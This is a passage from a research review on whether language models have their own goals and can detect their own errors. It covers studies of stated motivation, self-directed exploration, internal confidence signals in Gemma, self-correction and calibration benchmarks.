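Some of these entries are debatable. Whether something counts as "inside" the system depends on where one draws the boundary. The program that computes a robot's curiosity reward may run on the robot, whereas the program that computes a language model's training loss is not part of the model that people use. Some researchers reward a model for its own confidence, which is internal in the same way as curiosity. Whether a curious robot explores for its own sake depends on whether one thinks a machine can find exploring satisfying, which can't be determined from the reward formula. The robot's penalty for a low battery imitates a need, but the engineers could just as easily have rewarded a flat battery. This is presumably why Jaeger and colleagues, who trace relevance to the needs of living things, would not accept the penalty as a substitute for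 such needs.

People chose the formula for every machine reward in the table, so all of these rewards are externally specified. The intrinsic ones leave more to the system, because the designer of a learning-progress reward doesn't choose which puzzle the system works on. But *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an engineered signal still defines what counts as development.

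### Stated motives and free choices

Language models don't normally have any of these rewards, but their training may have given them something that works like a motive. One way to look for it is to ask the models. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings and tedious tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, got low ones. The ratings were also stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the first and second times the researchers asked.

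The ratings predicted the models' choices when, in separate sessions, each model was told to pick one of two tasks and do it. The larger the gap between the two ratings, the more likely the model was to pick the higher-rated task. When a model was given the same pair twice and picked the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. However, the researchers stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen, so no model had to do the task it picked.

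The ratings also had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the models' work, as scored by another language model, which accounts for 11% to 17% of the variation in quality. Part of the correlation may come from the tasks themselves, because models could give high ratings to tasks they do well.

Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that put the same prefix sentences before every task. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' ratings, and saying that effort would make no difference lowered them. The models also avoided tasks that the prefix described as futile. Discouraging prefixes made the models' answers shorter and worse, while encouraging ones had mixed effects.

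These results show that models' reported motivation correlates with their behavior. They are weaker evidence that the motives are the models' own, because a sentence written by someone else could raise or lower them. A bonus also changes people's motivation, but people can spend it. The models may only have learned how people write about rewards. In the same study, 162 people rated how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the ratings for humans and 0.39 with those for AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model cannot do. People expected high motivation for this task from humans but not from AI.

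Nahum and colleagues make no claim about internal states, and the models they tested are old (GPT-4o was among the strongest). The study also couldn't show that a model does anything for its own sake, because the models never had a chance to work on a task without being told to.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models more freedom. They adapted a game in which 175 people had played an apprentice alchemist. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe, a fixed sequence of two or four ingredients. The game then showed whether the guess was right. It ended with a test on all six potions. The people didn't know the test was coming and earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own idea.

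Five models played a text version 50 times each. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the share of correct recipes, and the third shows how often a player chose the same potion twice in a row. The last column measures how varied the potion choices were, using entropy, this time with natural logarithms. It would be 0 for a player who always chose the same potion and 1.79 for one who chose all six equally often.

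| | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the surprise test | Repeated the last potion | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept brewing the same potion. Its median test score was 0.17, the score for knowing one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, usually without finding the recipe. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro explored in much the same way as people did, and it learned nearly everything. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, varied its choices but learned little.

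The earlier paper that reported the human data concluded that people's choices depended on a form of learning progress. GPT-5's choices clearly didn't, since it repeated a recipe it already knew and could learn nothing more from. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, but prompting it to reason step by step made it repeat itself even more. Telling GPT-5 and Qwen3 to act like a student taking part in a study made little difference. The newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, also tended to repeat its choices, whether they succeeded or not.

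GPT-5 may still have had a goal. The instructions explained how to make a potion and didn't ask anyone to learn all six, so successfully brewing the same one repeatedly was a reasonable way to play. A system could have a goal of its own and still choose quite differently from a person. Molinaro and colleagues measured whether models choose goals as people do, from options the experimenters had already set. Most of the models did not, though Gemini's results show that this is not a limitation of language models in general.

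### Goals that nobody assigned

If a model pursues something other than its assigned goal, the prompt no longer fully explains its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a small example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through grids towards a marked square, one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to fetch a key, it reached the square in every run.

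The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves followed a shortest route, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same layout without a key.

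Nobody asked for the key, so the model's attraction to it is not a goal assigned in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress the association. If so, the attraction is like a habit left over from training that interferes with the task. One could call it the model's own because no designer chose it, but it made the model worse at judging what was relevant.

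The same study looked for the assigned goal inside the model. Non-linear probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, which placed the target within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the recovered map. Some mistakes therefore look like sensible steps towards a misplaced target.

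This is evidence that the goal is internal in the sense that the model represents where the target is, although the goal came from the prompt. The evidence that this representation affects the model's moves is weaker. Replacing activations in a single layer did not change the moves, and the researchers saw an effect only when they changed all the layers at once. They also tested just one model on a very simple task.

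Cloos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 no task and no score. They connected it to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and ran thirteen separate copies for thirty hours each. Every hour they reset the island and cleared the model's conversation, but each agent could keep notes in files. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue "doing whatever you want to do".

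The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground and bowled with the rock. Their interests diverged, although they all started from the same position. One agent spent 25 consecutive sessions making pictures out of the cubes, choosing a new subject each time. Some agents also ran experiments, and six of them discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

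The agents learned things that were useful later. The researchers gave the experienced agents and thirteen new ones an hour to build as many five-block towers as they could. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the new ones. The model's weights had not changed, so the notes must have made the difference. When the researchers deleted from an agent's notes every mention of one technique for producing extra blocks, its average fell from six towers to two.

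This experiment comes the closest of those described here to activity for its own sake, since nothing on the island rewarded making a picture of a sailboat. But the agents still had some direction from their instructions, which described them as naturally curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that description and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so it can't be the whole explanation. The automatic messages may matter more, since without hourly resets the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

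Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things than those based on Claude, given the same description and the same island. The cause of the activity therefore seems to depend on how developers trained the model. It could be a general tendency to explore, or a learned idea of what a curious character would do on an island. Cloos and colleagues did not look for an internal mechanism, and they leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything.

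An agent that had set itself the challenge of juggling recorded a run of 50 cycles. It later checked the record and found that the catches had come too quickly to be genuine, because it had been picking the cube up again before it flew. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody else had set the challenge or given the agent the standard it used to reject its own result.

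Other agents were less careful. One wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing and marked the claim as "verified". It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, while the other twelve recorded how to jump onto one. Another agent noted, wrongly, that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built much taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Both agents had chosen their own activities for thirty hours without discovering the mistake.

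## What must happen inside a system for it to notice its own mistake?

The agent that cancelled its juggling record had a log to check, but a chatbot that answers a trivia question in two words has nothing similar. If it chose the answer it ranked most probable and then checks that answer with the same information, it should get the same answer again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its answer would not give the correct one at the first attempt.

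Research on human confidence suggests that a system can notice its own mistake if it has an additional signal about its answer that can conflict with the signal that produced the answer.

### Confidence from one signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model how a person notices their own mistake in a simple task. The person watches something move and says whether it is going left or right. The true direction d is 1 for right and −1 for left. The person receives noisy evidence X, which equals d on average and has a standard deviation of σ. They answer "right" if X is positive.

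In a first-order model, the choice and the confidence depend on the same evidence. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, this gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X| / σ²)).

With σ = 1, the person answers "right" if X = 0.4 and "left" if X = −0.4, with a confidence of 0.69 in both cases. Noticing a mistake in this task means having confidence below 0.5, because the other direction is then more likely. In a first-order model, confidence never falls below 0.5, because evidence for the other direction would already have changed the answer.

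More evidence can arrive after the choice. Suppose the person answered "right" on evidence of 0.4 and then receives new evidence of −1.0. The total becomes −0.6, and the probability that "right" was correct falls to 0.23. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model, and it is enough to detect some mistakes.

In a second-order model, confidence comes from a separate signal that is correlated with the evidence behind the choice. Fleming and Daw compare this to judging someone else's answer when you know their choice and have seen the same stimulus slightly differently. A less noisy checking signal catches more mistakes. If the two signals are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, they are the same signal, and the system can no longer detect its mistakes. The checking signal could come from a different part of the brain, but it could also be the activity behind the choice at a later moment,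 or a noisy copy of that activity.

People seem to have more than one signal. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* points out that people can recognize some of their own mistakes without feedback, and that models that derive confidence from the decision signal at the moment of choice can't explain this.

### Three departure times

The same reasoning applies to a language model choosing among several answers. Suppose a passenger asks when the last train leaves, and the model has three candidates:

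| Candidate | Probability while generating | Fit with the question, judged afterwards | Product, rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 23:10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 22:55 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Greedy selection, which always takes the most probable option, gives 23:40. If confidence comes only from the probabilities used to generate the answer, 23:40 also gets the highest confidence. Transforming those probabilities doesn't help. Squaring and rescaling them, for example, raises 23:40 to 0.66 but leaves the order the same. The later judgement adds new information, and multiplying the original probabilities by it puts 23:10 first.

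The argument assumes that the model always selects the most probable token and has only a single signal. Chatbots often select tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so this model would sometimes answer 22:55. The probabilities used to generate that answer would then be enough to show that two other candidates were better.

Even with greedy selection, a one-signal system choosing among more than two options can detect that its answer is doubtful, though it can't prefer a different one. If 23:40 had a probability of only 0.4, it could still be the best candidate while being more likely wrong than correct. This can't happen when the only options are left and right, because if one is probably wrong, the other is probably correct.

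Nothing in these formulas represents wanting to be right. The checking signal helps because it carries information about the train, and a person who didn't care about trains could have the same signal. Incentives enter later, when people decide whether to report a mistake. Fleming and Daw note that people set their own threshold for how low their confidence must be before they report one, and that they may move it when the incentives change. A goal can therefore affect how much doubt is enough to act on without being the source of the doubt. The framework doesn't explain how a system comes to have a checking signal, so it leaves open whether a system without goals would develop one.

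### A confidence signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for such a signal inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. The model gave short answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or has already done so while processing the answer.

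They could test this because a language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Their prompt had a line break between the answer and the request for a rating, so any information about confidence in the activations at the line break must have been there before the model reached the request.

The researchers averaged the activations from high-confidence answers and subtracted the average of those from low-confidence answers. Adding this difference to the activations at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Doing the same at the next token had no effect.

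They then replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's confidence fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of that confidence. In the reverse test, they replaced only the activations at the line break with an average, and this partly disrupted the ratings.

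To rule out the possibility that the line break stored only the answer, from which the model would work out its confidence later, the researchers moved activations between questions. When they replaced a high-confidence question's line-break activations with those of a low-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce this drop.

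Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked certain tokens from drawing on earlier ones. Stopping the last token before the rating from using the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shorter version of the prompt, stopping that token from using the line break changed about 21%. The model appears to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it gives a rating, though the researchers expect that other routes also contribute.

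A linear probe at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10%. The researchers also intervened at the token just before the answer, whose activations determine the answer's first token, and found no effect on stated confidence. So stated confidence reflects more than how probable the answer was during generation.

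The main findings held on mathematics problems and exam questions, with ratings from 0 to 100, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company. They largely held in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. However, averaging out the line break alone made little difference there, apparently because the written reasoning also carried information about confidence.

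### Checking and correcting

A system can have a confidence signal and still fail to use it to catch mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested error detection and correction on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma 3 27B answered each question by greedy selection and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, they added its verdict to what it had been shown and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

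Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that would be roughly:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma endorses the answer | 740 | 167 |
| Gemma rejects the answer | 15 | 78 |

The system missed most of its mistakes, but the answers it rejected were usually wrong. After rejecting a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one, and about a third of these new answers were right.

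To find out what the verdicts depended on, the researchers tried to predict them. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the answers Gemma endorsed from the ones it rejected, whether or not they were right. Token probabilities alone gave an AUROC of 0.668, and adding the stated confidence raised it to 0.832. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities barely predicted the verdict, while stated confidence still scored above 0.7, as one would expect if the verdict depends on something besides the signal that generated the answer. A linear probe at the line break reached 0.986, although Gemma had not yet reached the request for a verdict.

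A signal like this could reflect only how hard the question is. To check, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each question 20 times and measured its reliability by the share of answers it got right. They trained one probe to predict this share and another to predict the verdict, and the two probes relied on almost entirely unrelated activation patterns. The verdict therefore seems to depend on the particular answer and not just on the question.

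Predicting which mistakes Gemma could fix was much harder. For the 856 wrong answers that it changed, the stated confidence, token probabilities and verdict strength together did no better than chance (AUROC 0.475). The probe achieved 0.614, so the activations contain a little information about whether Gemma can find the right answer.

The researchers also had Gemma judge wrong answers that another model wrote for 1,929 of the questions. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. Gemma's own wrong answers came only from the questions it got wrong, whereas the other model's covered all of them, including the majority that Gemma could answer. Knowing the right answer makes it easier to reject a wrong one, so the difference isn't necessarily favouritism.

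To test causation, the researchers hid the answer from Gemma as in the earlier study, which almost abolished its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Knocking out only the line break had no effect, while knocking out the answer's last token seriously impaired the ability, and knocking out both impaired it further. So the line break can carry the evaluation, but Gemma doesn't need it there as long as the answer's last token carries the same information.

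Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.679 for predicting successful corrections. Gemma was also tested on MNLI, a task that asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the neutral cases analysed, it judged its own answers poorly, endorsing 55% of the right ones and 34% of the wrong ones. The probe still predicted successful corrections well, with an AUROC of 0.862. A probe for successful corrections trained on one task was close to chance on the other, so there is no sign of a general signal that the model can correct its mistake.

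Part of the 3.7-point rise in accuracy may come from Gemma being allowed to reason rather than from the check. The first prompt forbade any reasoning, but the last did not, and Gemma's second answers often contained some. Greedy selection rules out random variation between the two answers as an explanation.

### Acting on doubt

A confidence signal could affect only what a model reports about itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also affects the decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models it was better to be safe than sorry.

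GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question. The researchers then changed Gemma's activations. It abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the activations influence the decision to abstain, but it is less certain what they represent. The researchers chose the direction of the push by comparing questions by how far the model favoured its best answer over abstaining, so they may partly have been changing its tendency to abstain rather than its confidence.

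In all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' decisions to abstain therefore apparently depend partly on a self-assessment that is less accurate than their token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with a second-order account but does not rule out others.

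In the last part of the study, the prompt specified how confident the models had to be before answering. Raising this threshold made them abstain more, though GPT-4o was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, a threshold of only 46% was enough to make it abstain half the time. This parallels Fleming and Daw's point about incentives, because the model could compare its own confidence with the researchers' threshold, if imprecisely, without having chosen how cautious to be.

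### When checking makes answers worse

These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that language models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They asked a model to solve a problem, review its solution, and then answer again using that review. They called this intrinsic self-correction because the model receives no outside feedback. For comparison, they also ran a version in which they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model had the right answer.

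| Accuracy in % | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key prevented the models from abandoning right answers, and without it they lost more than they gained. Whether a review helps depends on a balance:

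change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × s,

where a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. The statistics for Gemma's trivia answers imply that it fixed about 310 and spoiled about 40. That makes f about 0.175 and s about 0.008, so the change is 0.043 − 0.006 = 0.037, the reported 3.7 points.

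The same two rates would hardly have improved GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics, because 95.5% of its answers were already right. Few answers needed fixing, and revision could spoil many others. A fall in accuracy shows that a model's revisions spoiled more answers than they fixed. This can happen even if the model is better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the fall doesn't prove that it has no information about its mistakes.

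Asking a model to review its answer can also do harm by itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request may bias the model towards picking another option, particularly when the wrong options look relevant to the question. They tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo, and after two reviews it got only one to three fewer answers right on a sample of 200 mathematics questions, a drop of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

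They also found a method that worked without any review. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of the mathematics problems with one attempt at each, and 88.2% when it answered each problem nine times and the most common answer was used. A debate between copies of the model reached 83.0% with the same number of responses. The vote uses only the generating process, but it doesn't rely on a single greedy answer. A system can therefore recover from some of its mistakes without judging a finished answer.

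Later work shows that the 2023 title is too sweeping, but the difficulty it describes remains. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that asking models whether they were sure still lowered accuracy, while Chen and colleagues (2025) improved reasoning by combining repeated answers with self-verification and correction. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes self-critique methods as brittle and mostly suited to large models that already reason well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and argues that the effect may vary by task.

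Developers have also begun to train models to revise their own answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two methods that do this with reinforcement learning, SCoRe and S²R. Huang and colleagues tested models that had to rely on a prompt, so their results don't set a limit on what training can achieve.

### Does the signal count as an evaluative mechanism?

An evaluative mechanism must score outputs and be able to reject them, however it arose. Gemma's signal comes in degrees and can lead the model to reject an answer it has just generated, and restoring the signal brings back the model's ability to judge. That seems to be enough for evaluating short factual answers.

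Kumaran and colleagues say that language models implement this arrangement spontaneously. Pre-training doesn't require it, but the models in these experiments had also been tuned, and some of that tuning may have favoured admitting doubt or correcting mistakes. The experiments did not include versions of the models from before the tuning, so they can't show where the signal came from.

It is also unclear what the signal measures. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The signal may track how well an answer seems to fit the question, and answers that seem to fit are often true. If so, a widespread misconception would presumably pass the check, just as many people accept it.

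These findings make the goal claim harder to defend. If Gemma has no goal of its own, a system without one can detect some of its own mistakes. If it does have one, premise 4 of the argument against self-assessment is false, because that premise says a language model has only a training loss that others chose. A defender of the goal claim could still argue that Gemma, like the station software that compares replies with a timetable, does not assess its outputs. But the defender would then have to explain what is missing, since the signal affects the model's own verdicts and decisions and is not just something researchers can measure.

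Initiative may be what is missing. Gemma had a confidence signal before it was asked for one, but in these experiments it acted on the signal only when prompted to give a rating, a verdict or a new answer, or when offered the option to abstain. Someone who wanted to be right would presumably reconsider without being asked. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes revise a step unprompted, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training has taught these models to act on the same signal.

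The evidence about internal signals also comes from a narrow range of models, with between 7 and 27 billion weights. Researchers need access to a model's internals to intervene in it, and the developers of the most capable models generally don't give that access to outsiders. A replication by an unconnected group would be valuable, because the three Kumaran studies all come from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and Daw co-wrote two of them as well as the theory they draw on. Most of the experiments also prevented the models from reasoning in writing. The line break mattered least in Magistral, the only reasoning model among those with internal measurements.

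## How well do models judge whether their answers are correct?

Most research on self-assessment compares a model's confidence with an answer key. The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which asked models whether their own answers were true and also had them estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. It found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later researchers have been less sure what this confidence represents.

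### Five ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is token probability. If a model writes "23", ":" and "10" with probabilities of 0.6, 1 and 0.8, the probability of "23:10" is 0.48. But this covers only one wording, and the model may have given a probability of 0.3 to "ten past eleven", which is the same answer.

A researcher can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to "yes". Another method is to ask the model for its confidence as a number or a phrase.

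Another measure is how far repeated answers to the same question agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used a version called semantic entropy, which first groups the answers by meaning:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) ln p(m),

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Suppose that six answers out of ten mean 23:10, in three wordings that occur twice each, while three say 23:40 and one says 22:55. The semantic entropy is 0.90. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.56 and make the model look less certain than it is.

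Finally, a researcher can train a linear probe on the model's activations.

| Method | What it measures directly |
|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write these exact words |
| Asking whether the answer is true | How strongly the model endorses the answer |
| Stated confidence | What the model reports |
| Agreement among samples | How concentrated the model's answers are |
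| Linear probe | Whatever in the activations went along with being right |

None of these is correctness itself. Each tends to go along with it, and how closely depends on the model and the questions.

### Stated confidence in recent models

The quality of stated confidence varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures it with the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

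where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always said 50% would get 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, although it was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, so a constant 50% would have been more useful. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

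A strong model can still be badly overconfident. In the easier condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. Almost all its answers were in this range, so its confidence scores were little help in finding the mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more varied confidence scores. None of the models abstained, though the scoring did not take abstaining into account.

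Good calibration doesn't necessarily show that a model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 results in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence in each proof. At one setting, an external checker accepted 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, and the typical gap between confidence and acceptance was only 2 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting, the figures were 15.6% and 4.3 points. Opus could have achieved its low error by giving every proof about a 2% chance of being correct, according to the benchmark's own analysis.

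Other self-ratings may predict a model's errors better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence for most models, and using the best single rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most useful on recall.

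The models also rated how relevant each task was to their goals, and these ratings were almost unrelated to whether they had succeeded. This is weak evidence about goals, because the researchers deliberately left the word "goals" undefined and the ratings may not correspond to anything in the model.

Psychologists define metacognition as monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers disagree about how to define it for language models and whether the models have it. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 36 people on a wide range of tests. The best model scored 66.8 overall, about the same as the best group of people (66.7), but most models did markedly worse than people on metacognition.

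### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can try to improve poor stated confidence by training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models with public weights to state their confidence more accurately, then examined what the models had learned. The multiple-choice questions had four or ten options and covered science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave their confidence before answering and could not reason in writing. The researchers kept whole topics out of the training, so a model might train on other branches of medicine, for example, and see ophthalmology only in the test.

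In this study, a model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if one option gets all the probability and 0 if all the options get the same.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to write down its confidence as a number. The correlation between these numbers and accuracy averaged only 0.04. They then gave a copy of each model a small set of extra weights and a probe, and trained both to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The correlation on the test topics rose to 0.73, with improvements for every model and dataset. Some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of asking for a number. The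 trained copies could estimate accuracy but could no longer answer the questions.

Whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This is probably because the arithmetic test was very similar to the arithmetic training, while the medical test covered new topics. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less like those in training.

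Consistency is a reasonable guide for a competent model, which gives the same answer again and again mostly when it knows the answer. It fails when the model has learned something false. Suppose a railway used to run its last train at 23:40 and now runs it at 23:10. The table shows how three models might divide their probability among four options:

| | 22:55 | 23:10 (right) | 23:40 | 00:15 | Accuracy | Consistency |
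|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the new timetable | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learned the old timetable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The model that learned the old timetable is exactly as consistent as the one that knows the new timetable. Sampling doesn't expose the error either, because ten answers from the mistaken model would most likely all be 23:40, which would give a semantic entropy of zero. Yax and colleagues saw this pattern on the medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option on many of them, so its accuracy there was near zero, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of pure guessing.

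A model can learn about such errors if its training includes similar questions. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer learning from experience which topics a model is bad at. This knowledge doesn't extend to unfamiliar topics, where the model can rely only on its own probabilities. In Fleming and Daw's terms, those probabilities are a first-order signal, because the model's confidence and its answer come from the same source.

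Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect on its own an error that it makes consistently. They cite work suggesting that people's confidence in what they perceive also reflects self-consistency more than accuracy. Wanting to be right wouldn't by itself help someone who had learned an outdated timetable. It might lead them to look up the new one, but the correction would then come from the new timetable.

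The experiment tested only small models with compressed weights, and only on multiple-choice questions. A large model that reasons at length may have other ways to detect errors in answers it gives with high confidence.

### Self-knowledge or shared difficulty?

A model could also predict its accuracy quite well by recognising hard questions, without using any information specific to itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested for this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. Before attempting each question, the models predicted, yes or no, whether they could solve it.

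On factual questions, the models gave similar judgments of which questions were hard but had different thresholds for answering yes. Moran and Whiting assumed that each yes or no reflects a hidden, continuous score, and that a model answers yes when the score passes its own threshold. They then estimated how closely these scores were correlated across models. On the general-knowledge benchmark, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation.

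This shared factor would still be useful if it reflected what the models can do. It correlated at 0.59 with the corresponding factor in their performance on general knowledge, but the correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

Moran and Whiting also compared the models in pairs. If model A is more confident than model B that it can answer a question, A should do better on it. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even this tiny effect disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy.

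One mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that did not disappear. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just tried to solve it and reported whether they had succeeded.

In another test, the researchers asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. They compared this with the average judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier trained on surface features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as length and words like "maybe" and "wait". The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model was right.

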